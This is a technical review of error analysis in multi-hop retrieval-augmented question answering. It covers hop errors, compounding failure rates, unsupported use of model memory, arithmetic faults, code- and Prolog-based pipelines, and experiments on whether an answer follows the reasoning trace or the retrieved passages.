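Two studies classified faulty reasoning by hand. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 on 240 questions from the three standard benchmarks. Annotators reviewed 1,440 outputs, of which 1,080 remained after questions whose passages lacked the answer were removed.

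They counted a hop each time a model drew evidence from a new document, compared the result with the benchmark's own chain, and put each output into one of seven categories:

- the right number of hops, all correct
- the right number of hops, some wrong
- too few hops, all correct
- too few hops, some wrong
- extra hops after the chain is complete ("trailing irrelevance")
- extra hops before or among the needed ones ("early irrelevance")
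- a misreading of the question

For the Ardell question, a model that worked out 56 and then discussed the chairman would show trailing irrelevance, while a model that examined the chairman's career before looking for the founder would show early irrelevance.

Extra hops were the most persistent error, more common than stopping short. The annotators marked between 36.7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 61.7% (the smallest Qwen model) of MuSiQue outputs as "overthinking", meaning the output circled back repeatedly or included needless detail. Wrong answers were more common when irrelevant reasoning came early than when it came at the end, plausibly because an early detour can affect later hops. Settling a hop too early therefore seems to be a smaller problem for reasoning models than pursuing unnecessary ones.

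These categories measure departures from the expected chain, but the passages may still support a detour. For example, a model can describe the chairman at length using only information from passage 4. Unsupported statements are more likely in the categories with wrong hops and in misreadings. Misreadings were especially common on "inference" questions, such as those asking for someone's grandchild. The smallest Qwen model misread 30% of these questions and produced a fully correct chain for only 10%.

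In *TASR-RAG*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked only at failures in which the search had already found the needed evidence. Their system splits a question into triples with unknowns, such as ⟨Ardell Bridge, builder, ?Firm⟩. It ranks the documents for each triple, has a model answer it, and substitutes that answer into the next one. They report that 64.5% of the failures arose after ranking, and they give the mix of errors in each stage. Multiplying a stage's share of the failures by an error's share within that stage gives the error's share of all the failures they inspected.

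| Error | What goes wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Matching and ranking | The system ranks or filters the documents badly. | 36% |
| Extraction | The model has the evidence but does not produce the exact answer string. | 21% |
| Context | The model draws a wrong result from the passages. | 19% |
| Synthesis | The steps look consistent, but the final answer does not agree with them. | 10% |
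| Propagation | The system carries a wrong value into a later step. | 8% |
| Decomposition | The sub-questions are faulty. | 6% |

The 64.5% does not measure unsupported inference, because many of the extraction errors are only differences in format, such as an abbreviation or a differently written date. Context, synthesis and propagation errors together make up about 37% of the failures and are the most likely to involve a statement that the passages do not support. The categories overlap. If the system mistook the chairman for the founder, the first wrong step would be a context error and the next a propagation error, and an annotator would have to choose one label. Sun and colleagues do not say how many failures they inspected, so the percentages are a rough guide.

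### How errors compound

Small error rates at each hop compound over a chain. By the p^k rule from the discussion of MuSiQue, if each hop is right 90% of the time and hops are independent, the whole chain is right 81% of the time for two hops, 73% for three and 66% for four.

The formula describes the chain, not the answer. The chance of a right answer also includes the cases in which the chain is wrong and the answer comes out right anyway:

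P(answer right) = P(chain right) + P(chain wrong) × P(answer right | chain wrong)

If a fifth of the faulty four-hop chains still ended in the right answer, accuracy would be about 73% (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.2).

Errors at different hops are not independent, for several reasons. One is that a later hop can repair an earlier error. If the first Ardell summary names the chairman as founder but the second search returns passage 2 again, the model can notice the conflict and correct itself. When Pothuru and colleagues damaged the evidence at one hop, as described above, their agent still answered correctly in 82% to 84% of cases because it could search again.

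A later hop can also hide an error. If the question were whether the founder was over 40 when the bridge opened, a model that had picked the chairman would calculate an age of 49 and still correctly answer yes. Comparisons and yes-or-no questions hide many such errors because they have few possible answers.

Errors also cluster, since some questions are harder at every hop. If accuracy per hop is 98% on half the questions and 82% on the other half, the average is still 90%, but 69% of four-hop chains are right, compared with 66% if accuracy were 90% on every question. This is because more of the errors fall in chains that would have failed anyway.

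Reasoning steps depart from the benchmark's own breakdown of the question more often in longer chains, because each hop tends to be harder. *THOR* (Ling, Xu and Sun, 2026) measured these departures with GPT-4o as the judge. When a model reasoned step by step on MuSiQue, they occurred at 6.7% of steps in two-hop questions, 16.4% in three-hop questions and 29.2% in four-hop questions. If steps were independent, 25% of four-hop chains would follow the breakdown throughout at the measured rate, compared with 76% at the two-hop rate.

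Ling and colleagues also measured how often the reasoning lost track of the right entity. The rate fell from 21.4% to 17.4%, then rose to 25.9%. Their test checks whether the retrieved evidence mentions the entity named in the sub-question. It would miss the Ardell error, because a sub-question about the chairman's birth would retrieve passage 4, which does mention him. Ling and colleagues explain that such a mistake persists because the later hops can be consistent with one another while all depending on the same wrong premise.

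Yadav and colleagues found an even steeper fall. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 produced a fully correct chain for 53% of two-hop MuSiQue questions, 16% of three-hop ones and 9% of four-hop ones. If each hop had succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-hop result, the last two figures would have been 39% and 28%. But the samples were small. The published percentages fit 30, 19 and 11 questions, so the 9% is probably a single chain. The 70-billion-parameter version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet held up better as chains grew longer, although Claude also took early detours more often, reaching 45% of four-hop questions, or about 5 of 11.

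### Hints and memory

When a passage almost states the fact a model needs, the model may write the fact down as if the passage stated it. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a question asking whether Heinrich Gerhard Kuhn and Elfie Pertramer were from the same country. The passages call Kuhn a British physicist and Pertramer a German actress, and the model concluded that they were from different countries. But a British physicist may come from another country. Kuhn was born in Germany, and the reference answer is yes.

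In another example, the question is where the designer of the Peter and Paul Fortress died. The retrieved passage describes the fortress as the original citadel of St Petersburg, designed by Domenico Trezzini, but does not mention where he died. A model that answered "Saint Petersburg" from this passage would be right, but only because Trezzini happened to die in the city where he built the fortress.

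The other common source of unsupported statements is the model's own memory. Of the 500 Qwen3 responses that Chen and colleagues labelled by type of reasoning, 39.0% drew on the model's own knowledge as well as the passages. In a typical response of this kind, the model writes that the passages don't mention something and then supplies it.

The 39.0% includes responses in which the model used its knowledge only to check a passage or settle a conflict between passages, so it is not a rate of unsupported answers. The labels also do not record whether the remembered facts were true. They cover only what the model wrote, so a model that remembered the answer and then wrote an argument from the passages would count as relying on the passages.

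Unsupported statements often begin with a poor search. Ji and colleagues built a checker that compares each step of a model's reasoning with the evidence retrieved so far. It flags a gap when the step contradicts the evidence, when the evidence is about something else, or when the evidence is relevant but does not establish the claim. They ran it on the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B for 82 questions. In 79% of the wrong answers in which the checker found a gap, the first gap occurred when the search returned evidence about something else and the model continued anyway.

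The checker also missed some errors, finding no gap in 13 of the wrong answers. In six of these, the evidence was right but too coarse, such as a birth year when the question needed a full date of birth. The figure of 57 in the Ardell summary came from evidence of this kind.

### Right answers without support

A wrong chain of reasoning can end in a right answer, so accuracy overstates how often the reasoning was sound. In a test by Ji and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered 13 of 82 questions correctly, and a checker found a gap in the reasoning for 12 of those 13.

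The figure is less reliable than it looks because an automated checker found those gaps. Two human annotators also labelled all 181 steps, with a third settling disagreements, and judged that 59% had a gap. The checker's published precision and recall imply that it flagged 107 steps, including 31 of the 77 sound ones, or about 40%. If its false alarms were independent, it would flag at least one step in about 64% of two-step chains with no gap. Most questions had about two steps, so it would flag about eight of 13 sound answers. Ji and colleagues name comparison questions as a source of false alarms, because the checker struggles with conclusions that combine several earlier facts. The checker flagged twelve answers, more than the eight expected from false alarms alone, so some of the correct answers probably did lack support, but we cannot tell from the data how many.

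Tao and colleagues tested support by removing it. For each question that a model had answered correctly, they deleted the evidence for one hop, asked again, and repeated this for every hop. Their measure, the behavioral necessity rate, is the share of deletions that make the model lose the right answer, calculated for each question and then averaged over questions:

BNR = average over correctly answered questions of (deletions that break the answer ÷ deletions tried)

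Suppose a model answers 56 to the Ardell question. It might stop giving that answer when passage 1 or passage 3 is removed but still give it without passage 2. The remaining passages would then give birth dates for only two people, and the words "a later chairman" suggest that the chairman was not the founder, so the model could pick Maren by elimination. Its BNR on this question would be 2/3, and its answer without passage 2 would be right but unsupported.

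The table shows averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. As a control, Tao and colleagues deleted a similar amount of irrelevant text.

| Measure | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all passages | 87.4% | 81.2% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy, one hop's evidence deleted | 65.4% | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy, irrelevant text deleted | 87.3% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
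| BNR | 27.4% | 16.6% | 17.0% |

The models still gave the right answer after about three-quarters of the deletions on MuSiQue and more than four-fifths on the other two datasets. The share is lower on MuSiQue because its construction filtered out many shortcuts, but even there the models didn't need most of the hops.

The reasoning step seems to fill gaps from memory or by guessing. On the 73 questions compared above, the BNR rose from 23.3% to 57.9% when Tao and colleagues replaced the names and rewrote the evidence. Much of that rise probably comes from preventing models from using memory, since they could not have learned facts about invented people, although the rewriting also split some facts into several pieces. Adding rival paths raised the rate to 91.3%. Without rivals, a model that lacks one link can often guess it because only one candidate fits.

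A model with a low BNR may still have used the evidence. A person who already knows where Thom Yorke was born can read and use the passage, but would also answer correctly without it. Tao and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that BNR shows whether an answer survives the deletion, not what the model did internally. Most of their figures also come from one run per condition, so variation between runs may account for some of the lost or recovered answers.

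The small models in the weakest-link study scored almost zero on MuSiQue without any passages, but this does not contradict these results. Most of them replied that the question was unanswerable, so their low scores don't show that they knew nothing. A model given some of the passages has less reason to decline to answer and can fill in what is missing.

### Is it a fault to use memory when the result is true?

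One view is that the reasoning step is at fault when it states a fact from the model's memory, even if the fact is correct. People use retrieval so that they can trace an answer to a source, and a remembered fact has none. Relying on memory can also give a correct answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. Ji and colleagues describe cases in which the model found partly relevant evidence and filled in the rest from memory incorrectly, and the checker did not catch the error. Memory can also be out of date, and it does not cover a company's private files. AgentGrad's prompt for GPT-5-mini follows this view, since it allows only facts from the summaries.

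Another view is that users want a true answer, even if the passages don't fully support it. In Nahid and Rafiei's test, GPT-4o often answered HotpotQA questions correctly with some of the labelled evidence missing, and a strict rule requiring support from the passages would have turned many of those answers into refusals. The model's memory can also correct a wrong passage, which is why GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini includes an instruction to fix doubtful dates.

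Any reader also needs background knowledge. StepGap's checker accepts "Britain is not Germany" without a source. It also accepts a passenger total for the airport terminal in Whitehorse, Canada, as the answer to a question about the airline there. Ji and colleagues defend this because only one commercial airline uses the terminal, but that fact comes from outside the quoted passage. A stricter version of the checker, which used a language model throughout, rejected the same step. The two versions differed on how much a reader may assume, not on what the passage said.

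Much of the dispute goes away if the summary shows where each fact came from. "Maren was born on 4 September 1874 (from memory; no passage gives the date)" and "Maren was born on 4 September 1874" lead to the same answer, 56. But only the first lets an answering step that receives just the summary treat the date with caution, and lets a person checking the answer see which fact to look up. Using a correct fact from memory is a fault mainly when the summary attributes it to the passages.

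## Where do arithmetic errors enter?

A model can take every fact correctly from the passages and still give the wrong number, and it can also work out a sum perfectly using the wrong facts. The Ardell question shows the difference, because its answer comes from a short formula:

age = (year of opening − year of birth) − b

Here b is 1 if the bridge opened before the founder's birthday that year, and 0 otherwise. For Ilse Maren this gives (1931 − 1874) − 1 = 56. Five kinds of fault can produce a different number.

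| Fault | What happens | Answer | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operand | The chairman's birth year replaces Maren's: 1931 − 1881 − 1. | 49 | Search, reading, or copying a number into the sum |
| Wrong operation or unit | The model counts the calendar years in which she was alive: 1931 − 1874 + 1. | 58 | Turning the question into a formula |
| Wrong calculation | The model writes 1931 − 1874 = 47, then subtracts 1. | 46 | Whichever step does the sum |
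| Missed condition | The model leaves out b. | 57 | The formula, or a summary without the day and month |
| Lost number | The summary works through 57 to reach 56, and the answering step copies the 57. | 57 | The answering step |

Answering 678, Maren's age in whole months, would be a unit fault. The operand error in the first row often starts with a wrong bridge entity, but a model can also write down the right date and then use a different one in the subtraction.

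Usually, the GEPA program does the sum in its second summary, and a BRIEF pipeline does it in the answering step. The answer alone does not identify the fault, because an answer of 57 can come from an incomplete formula, an incomplete summary or a copying mistake.

### Why a brief answering step cannot redo the sum

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. It can handle a longer calculation by writing down partial results, which it then reads as input for the next step. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, write the probability of a complete correct response as a product:

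p(r₁, …, rₙ, y | x) = p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × p(y | x, r₁, …, rₙ)

Here x is the problem, r₁ to rₙ are the written steps, and y is the final answer. If x includes the two Ardell dates, r₁ could be "1931 − 1874 = 57" and r₂ could be "her birthday was still to come". To write y, the model then only has to subtract 1 from 57.

An instruction to give only the answer removes the reasoning r₁ to rₙ and leaves p(y | x). The model must then do the subtraction and check the birthday before it writes the first token of its answer, and it has no space afterwards to correct a mistake. Many models can do a calculation this small, but adding up twenty table rows is much harder. A brief answering step can therefore copy a result from the summary but can do little to check it.

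A reasoning model with its thinking mode on has room to calculate even when its visible answer is short. Thinking was off in the tests of separate answer calls described above.

### Questions that need arithmetic

Multi-hop questions call for arithmetic in four common forms, and these differ in how much a small mistake matters.

Calculating an age or interval requires two dates and a rule for handling the days and months. A one-year error in either date usually makes the answer wrong by one year.

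Comparisons are less sensitive to wrong numbers, because only the order matters. A model that misreads Maren's birth year as 1847 would still correctly answer that she was older than the chairman.

A count can also be wrong because the search missed an item. If it finds six of seven items, the count comes out as 6, and nothing in the answer shows that one is missing.

Sums and averages over tables need the right rows as well as the right operation. A model that includes a "Total" row in its sum counts everything twice.

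*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRAMES, an early test that covers all four. People wrote its 824 questions, each from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. FRAMES leaves out yes-or-no questions so that models gain little by guessing, and it labels each question with one or more types of reasoning.

| Type | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Counting, comparing or calculating | How many times faster one bird flies than the fastest human runs |
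| Tabular | Reading figures from tables | The number of runs a cricketer scored in a World Cup |
| Temporal | Working along a timeline | Who won an Oscar sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won his |
| Multiple constraints | Finding the one thing that meets several conditions | An airport near the crossing of two highways |
| Post-processing | Converting the result at the end | Giving a year in Roman numerals |

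Krishna and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model released in May 2024, and used a language model to grade the answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.408 |
| The top 2 articles from one word-matching search | 0.452 |
| The top 4 articles from one search | 0.474 |
| Articles from five rounds of search | 0.66 |
| All the gold articles | 0.729 |

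In each of the five rounds, the model wrote five queries, and the program added up to ten new articles per query to its context. An earlier version, with two articles per query, reached only about 0.52. In that version, the model kept writing similar queries and did not recover after going in a wrong direction. For the better version, Krishna and colleagues added examples of good query sequences and told the model to avoid repeats and think step by step.

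Even when given every gold article, the model got 27% of the questions wrong. About 80% of those errors, or roughly 22% of the whole set, were on questions labelled numerical, tabular or post-processing. But the labels describe the question, not the mistake. If the model failed an age question because it read the wrong birth date, the error would count as numerical even though the subtraction was right.

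On numerical questions, the best searching pipeline scored higher than the single call given all the gold articles. Missing evidence cannot explain the gap, because the gold articles contained the needed facts. Extra text in the articles may have made the figures harder to find, or the model may have worked through too few steps in the single call. These results are for a 2024 model, so they are more useful for comparing the set-ups than for judging what current models can do.

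### Is it the number or the sum?

Researchers have to read a model's written reasoning to separate operand errors from calculation errors. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *LongReasonArena* for a task that needs only subtraction and lookups. In their benchmark, models carry out algorithms step by step without running code. GPT-5 solved 84.2% of the shortest problems and 27.8% of the longest, which need an estimated one million or more tokens of reasoning.

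The closer analysis used QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and a task called Two Sum. The model gets a list of numbers and must find the positions of two that add up to a given target. It can subtract each number from the target and check whether the result is also in the list. QwQ's accuracy fell as the list grew, and it failed completely at 1,000 numbers, yet 98% of the equations in its reasoning were correct.

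The failures were in the lookups. In one case the target was 1,973, and QwQ correctly calculated that −29,780 had to be paired with 31,753. It then wrote that 31,753 was not in the list, although it had already passed that number at position 156. In another case it skipped the number at position 75 and assigned that position to the next number, which shifted every later position by one. The second mistake resembles the one that leads to 49 in the Ardell example, where the arithmetic is right but a number has the wrong label.

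Two Sum also tolerates arithmetic errors unusually well, because each subtraction is independent of the others and only the one at the right position has to be correct. In a running total, each result feeds into the next, so if 98% of steps were right, only about 36% of 50-step totals would be right (0.98⁵⁰). A question like Ardell needs perhaps one to three operations, so the same error rate would spoil 2% to 6% of answers.

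Ding and colleagues also had GPT-5 read QwQ's reasoning on problems that QwQ had got wrong, drawn from the whole benchmark. In 71.1% of these cases, QwQ had forgotten something it had established earlier or misread its input.

Li and colleagues sorted errors into finer categories. They tested four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on seven kinds of artificial problem whose length they could control. They use "hop" for any reasoning step, including a single addition. The table shows the most common errors on some of the longest problems.

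| Problem | Model | Accuracy | Main error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract 50 numbers | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | Takes the wrong term from the list | 76.3% |
| Add and subtract 50 numbers | Qwen3-8B | 92.6% | Takes the wrong term from the list | 80.0% |
| Multiply a 3-digit by a 6-digit number | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | Picks the wrong digit, or puts a partial result in the wrong decimal place | 96.3% |
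| Track folder depth over 30 moves | Llama-3-8B | 14.1% | Gets a step of adding or subtracting one wrong | 93.4% |
| Count the students at work at a given time, out of 20 | Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | Misjudges whether the time falls within a student's hours | 98.7% |
| Track a coin through 50 actions | Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | Copies the final state wrongly into the answer | 72.4% |

For each of the four models, 76% to 91% of errors in the 50-number sums came from taking the wrong term. Addition mistakes and all other errors made up the rest. As in Two Sum, the models were better at adding than at keeping track of their position in the list. In the folder problem, however, Llama-3-8B mostly failed at adding or subtracting one.

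Two rows match Ardell faults that are easy to overlook. In the student problem, the model wrongly judged whether a time lies between two others, a check much like whether March comes before September. In the coin problem, a number is lost at the end. If each failed problem counts once, then on about 21% of all the problems (0.29 × 0.724), Llama-3-8B tracked the coin correctly through all 50 actions and then reported the wrong side.

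Li and colleagues also found signs that the right term was often available inside the model when it wrote the wrong one. When the model made an error, it spread its probability over more candidate tokens than when it was right. Switching off a single attention head, one of the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, often restored the correct token. They then trained a small classifier to choose which head to switch off whenever the model was uncertain. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 50-number sums from 39.2% to 46.0%. Accuracy reached 62.0% when they intervened exactly where the errors occurred, but a working system could not know those positions.

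All these problems are artificial, most are far longer than the sums in document questions, and the models are small. The large gap between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on the same sums suggests that the error rates go out of date quickly. The ranking of the faults will probably hold longer than the rates, so when a short sum over retrieved facts comes out wrong, it makes sense to check the inputs first.

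### Reasoning in text and reasoning in code

Tables are closer to real documents, and they allow a direct comparison between doing a sum in words and writing a program for it. *ASTRA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) converted complex tables into trees that keep each figure with its headings. DeepSeek-V3 then answered each question in two ways. In text mode, it moved through the tree, collected the relevant entries and worked out the answer in writing. In code mode, it received the tree's structure without the long values and wrote a Python program that fetched the values and calculated the answer. When the two answers differed, a small model, Qwen3-8B, chose between them.

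The three benchmarks were AIT-QA (airline company filings), SSTQA (irregular spreadsheets) and HiTab (statistical reports with many calculations). The scores are the percentages of answers that GPT-5 judged correct.

| Set-up | AIT-QA | SSTQA | HiTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the plain table | 78.5 | 63.2 | 82.0 |
| Tree, text mode | 86.1 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| Tree, code mode | 87.3 | 75.3 | 89.3 |
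| Qwen3-8B chooses between the two | 91.6 | 81.9 | 90.1 |
| Perfect choice between the two | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.1 |

Code mode scored 7.1 points higher than text mode on HiTab but 4.5 points lower on SSTQA. Text mode scored about the same as the plain table on HiTab, but 16.6 points higher on SSTQA. The tree format alone accounts for less than half of that gain. When DeepSeek-V3 received the tree in a single prompt, without the search, it scored 70.6 on SSTQA, 7.4 points above the plain table. The main difficulty is probably calculation in HiTab and finding the right cells in SSTQA.

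Guo and colleagues then examined 60 failures on SSTQA by hand.

| Type of error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model, usually in code mode, misjudged the table's structure | 22 | 36.7% |
| The benchmark's reference answer was wrong | 16 | 26.7% |
| Arithmetic or numerical logic | 12 | 20.0% |
| The model chose a summary row instead of the detail | 10 | 16.7% |

The 20% figure probably overstates the share of arithmetic errors among all failures, because these errors were concentrated in text mode and the sample overrepresents text-only failures. Guo and colleagues sampled 20 cases in which both modes failed, 20 in which only code failed, and 20 in which only text failed. From the accuracies above, both modes failed on 13.9% of all questions, only code on 10.8%, and only text on 6.3%, so text-only failures were a third of the sample but about a fifth of all failures.

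Guo and colleagues count 11 arithmetic errors in text mode and 4 in code mode, a total of 15, but the table lists 12. They do not explain the mismatch, although some cases may count under both modes. In text mode, the model found the right figures but made mistakes when adding a long series of decimals. In code mode, Python added correctly, but the model had written the wrong formula, such as a sum where the question needed an average, or had left "1,000" as text instead of converting it to a number.

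The wrong reference answers can inflate the count of numerical errors. One question asked for a "variance rate", and both modes gave −1.4, the percentage in the table. The reference answer was −2800, the absolute difference. Automatic scoring would count two numerical errors, although the models made none.

### Handing the work to a program

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code*, applied the same idea to questions over many documents. In their system, PyRAG, one model call splits the question into sub-questions and another writes a Python program that answers them in order. The program has two main tools: `retrieve`, which searches for passages, and `answer`, which asks a language model to answer a short question from them. An invented program for the Ardell question could look like this:

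```python
docs = retrieve("Who built the Ardell Bridge, and when did it open?")
firm = answer("Which firm built the Ardell Bridge?", docs)
opened = answer("On what date did the Ardell Bridge open?", docs)
docs = retrieve(f"Who founded {firm}?")
founder = answer(f"Who founded {firm}?", docs)
docs = retrieve(f"When was {founder} born?")
born = answer(f"When was {founder} born?", docs)
age = answer(f"Born on {born}: how old on {opened}?", docs)
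```

Each line stores its result under a name, and the braces insert a stored result into a later question. The opening date therefore reaches the last line unchanged, whereas a written summary might have shortened it to "1931". If the program stops with an error, such as an undefined name, the model receives the error message and corrects the program. If an `answer` call returns "unknown", the system reruns the program with ten passages for that step instead of five.

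In this design the program does the bookkeeping, but the language model still does the arithmetic, because the last line is another `answer` call. To hand over the subtraction as well, the last line would need to be replaced with something like this, where `to_date` turns written text into a date:

```python
b, o = to_date(born), to_date(opened)
age = o.year - b.year - ((o.month, o.day) < (b.month, b.day))
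```

The comparison in the final brackets computes b from the formula above. It is true when the opening falls earlier in the year than the birthday, and Python treats "true" as 1.

With Qwen2.5-7B in every role, PyRAG averaged 30.8 on exact match over five benchmarks, compared with 19.0 for a single search and 26.2 for the best other method that needed no training. On MuSiQue it scored 11.8, compared with 4.7 for a single search. It is unclear from these scores how much of the gain comes from better arithmetic, since PyRAG also searches more often and most of the benchmark questions ask for names.

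Wan, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *π-CoT*, used Prolog, a language for storing facts and finding values that satisfy a set of conditions. Their method, Prolog-initialised chain-of-thought, runs as follows:

1. A language model translates the question into a Prolog query made of small conditions. For Ardell the first part might be `built(F, "Ardell Bridge"), founded(P, F), born(P, D)`, where the capital letters are unknowns and each comma means "and".
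2. For each condition in turn, the system asks an ordinary question, retrieves passages and has the model answer. It then stores the answer as a Prolog fact, such as `founded("Ilse Maren", "Corran Steel")`.
3. Prolog works out which values fit all the conditions so far, and the system uses those values in the next question.
4. A final model call receives the passages, the stored facts in plain English and Prolog's answer, reasons in writing, and gives the final answer.

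Prolog can also count and apply if-then rules, so it can answer a "how many" question from the stored facts. With Llama-3.3-70B on 500 questions per benchmark, the method raised F1 from 40.4 with a single search to 57.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 52.6 to 59.1 on HotpotQA, and from 18.1 to 25.7 on MuSiQue. It averaged four to five model calls per question. The last call goes to a language model that still has all the passages, so it can correct a faulty Prolog result but can also replace a correct one.

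### What a program leaves unfixed

Running code removes most calculation errors. It also removes the copying error at the end if the program passes its result straight to the user, but the other faults remain.

A wrong value does not by itself cause a program to raise an error. If `answer` returns the chairman's date of birth, the Ardell program still calculates 49, and PyRAG's repair step is not triggered.

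A wrong formula also runs without raising an error. The two-line version above accounts for the birthday, but a model could easily write `o.year - b.year` instead and get 57. The program makes this mistake easier to spot, since a reviewer can see in one line that the formula ignores the month.

Missing values are the hardest case because "unknown" is a piece of text in Python, just like "Corran Steel", so the program may treat it as a fact. If the wider search also fails to find the builder, a program without a further check would search for "Who founded unknown?", and the model could pick some founder from the results. The final answer would then be a plausible age with no sign that the first hop had failed. The date conversion in the two-line version is safer here, because `to_date("unknown")` would normally stop the program.

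In Prolog, by contrast, a query has no solution if no stored fact satisfies one of its conditions, and the system can detect this. But counting still hides gaps. Wan and colleagues mention that the Harry Potter books have seven teachers of Defence Against the Dark Arts. If the search found only six, Prolog would count six correctly stored facts and return 6.

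## What does the answering step take from the summary, and when does it repeat a mistake?

The answering step mainly takes the summary's conclusion. If that conclusion is wrong and the passages contradict it, whether the step repeats the mistake depends largely on how it is run. A model that continues from its own thinking usually repeats the mistake, even with the correct passages in its input. A separate call given the same thinking and passages follows the passages much more often.

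Most of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues' October 2026 study, the one that found continuation and a separate answer call performed nearly equally well on ordinary questions. In a second experiment, they made the reasoning trace and the passages disagree. This can happen in a real system when a document changes after the model has reasoned about it, or when a later search finds a better document.

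### Making the trace and the passages disagree

The method needs an answer that appears in the passages, so the Ardell question won't work, because no passage contains "56". A shorter question, "Who founded the firm that built the Ardell Bridge?", would work. In the original passages, the answer is Ilse Maren. A second version of the passages replaces her name everywhere with an invented one, Edda Voss. The model reasons over each version separately, producing two traces, and the experimenter then combines each trace with each version of the passages.

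| | Trace from the original passages | Trace from the edited passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Original passages at answer time** | Both name Maren | Passages name Maren, trace names Voss |
| **Edited passages at answer time** | Passages name Voss, trace names Maren | Both name Voss |

Where both sources name the same person, the answer measures ordinary accuracy. Where they differ, it identifies the source the model followed.

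Li and colleagues built their pairs in four steps, starting from the first 2,000 validation questions of each benchmark:

1. They kept HotpotQA questions with a bridge entity and MuSiQue questions with two hops, provided that the answer was short and appeared in the gold paragraphs but not in the distractors. This left 1,246 and 973 questions.
2. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model proposed a different answer of the same type, such as another city for a city, and a program substituted it throughout the gold paragraphs. Automatic checks removed faulty edits, leaving 942 and 674.
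3. The same Gemma model answered from each version of the passages. If it did not recover the intended answer both times, they dropped the pair. This left 683 HotpotQA pairs and 417 MuSiQue pairs.
4. Each tested model wrote its two traces. They kept a pair only if each trace stated the answer of its own version and not the other one, which left 382 to 642 HotpotQA pairs and 281 to 364 MuSiQue pairs, depending on the model.

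In one HotpotQA case, the edit changed the birthplace of the television host Jimmy Fallon. Gemma4-E4B reasoned over the edited passage, which was then replaced with the original. The model still gave the edited birthplace when it answered as a continuation of its reasoning, but it gave the original birthplace when it answered in a separate call with the same reasoning trace.

### Which source the answer follows

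The table shows the conflicting combinations, with only gold passages in the input. The figures are percentages of answers, and the remaining answers matched both sources or neither.

| Benchmark and model | Continuation: follows passages | Continuation: follows trace | Separate call: follows passages | Separate call: follows trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 15.9 |
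| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 19.8 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 72.2 | 60.1 | 34.0 |
| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b | 11.8 | 82.6 | 62.1 | 31.1 |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 9.5 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 27.7 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 10.7 | 79.8 | 40.7 | 52.3 |

The separate call followed the passages 29.9 to 60.6 points more often. Each model answered the same pairs with the same traces under both set-ups, so the questions cannot explain the gap.

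Larger models were better at abandoning an outdated conclusion, but size did not solve the problem. On the HotpotQA pairs that all four Qwen3 sizes retained, continuation followed the passages in 8.7% of conflicts at 4 billion parameters and 21.4% at 32 billion. On MuSiQue, the figures were 4.3% and 18.6%. Li and colleagues tested the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro only with a separate call and only on 149 HotpotQA pairs, where it followed the passages in 58.4% of conflicts.

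The models' apparent tendency to follow the trace is probably due in part to memory. When the trace contained the original answer and the passages contained the edited one, the model might have known the original answer anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the passages in 77.9% of conflicts when they were unedited and in 38.9% when they were edited. The smaller models showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Some edited passages may also have kept a clue to the original answer, such as part of a name, that the automatic checks missed. But the separate call had an advantage of at least 25 points for every model, whether the passages were edited or unedited, so neither memory nor leftover clues can account for it.

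Distractors made the separate call less reliable. With the original distractors back in the input, gpt-oss-20b followed the passages in 41.3% of MuSiQue conflicts, down from 62.1%, and Qwen3-14B did so in 45.5% of HotpotQA conflicts, down from 60.1%. Gemma4-E4B hardly changed on HotpotQA (74.2% to 73.9%). A model has to find the right passage to notice a conflict, but it can take the answer from the trace without searching.

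These rates come from artificial conflicts. A real update would rarely change only a name, and a newer document often includes a date or an explanation that might help the model. Step 4 also removed traces that did not clearly state an answer, so the results may not hold for vaguer summaries. The direct comparison covers three models of modest size on two English benchmarks. The gap could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere, though only a large change would reverse it.

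### Why the order of the inputs matters

Li and colleagues changed one element of the separate call at a time to find out which difference between the two set-ups matters most. The figures are again the percentage of conflicts in which the answer followed the passages.

| Benchmark and model | Continuation | Separate call, trace last | Separate call, passages last | Passages last, trace labelled as the model's own |
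|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 70.8 | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 37.8 | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 28.8 | 60.1 | 66.2 |
| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b | 11.8 | 41.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 9.5 | 22.9 | 59.5 | 66.5 |
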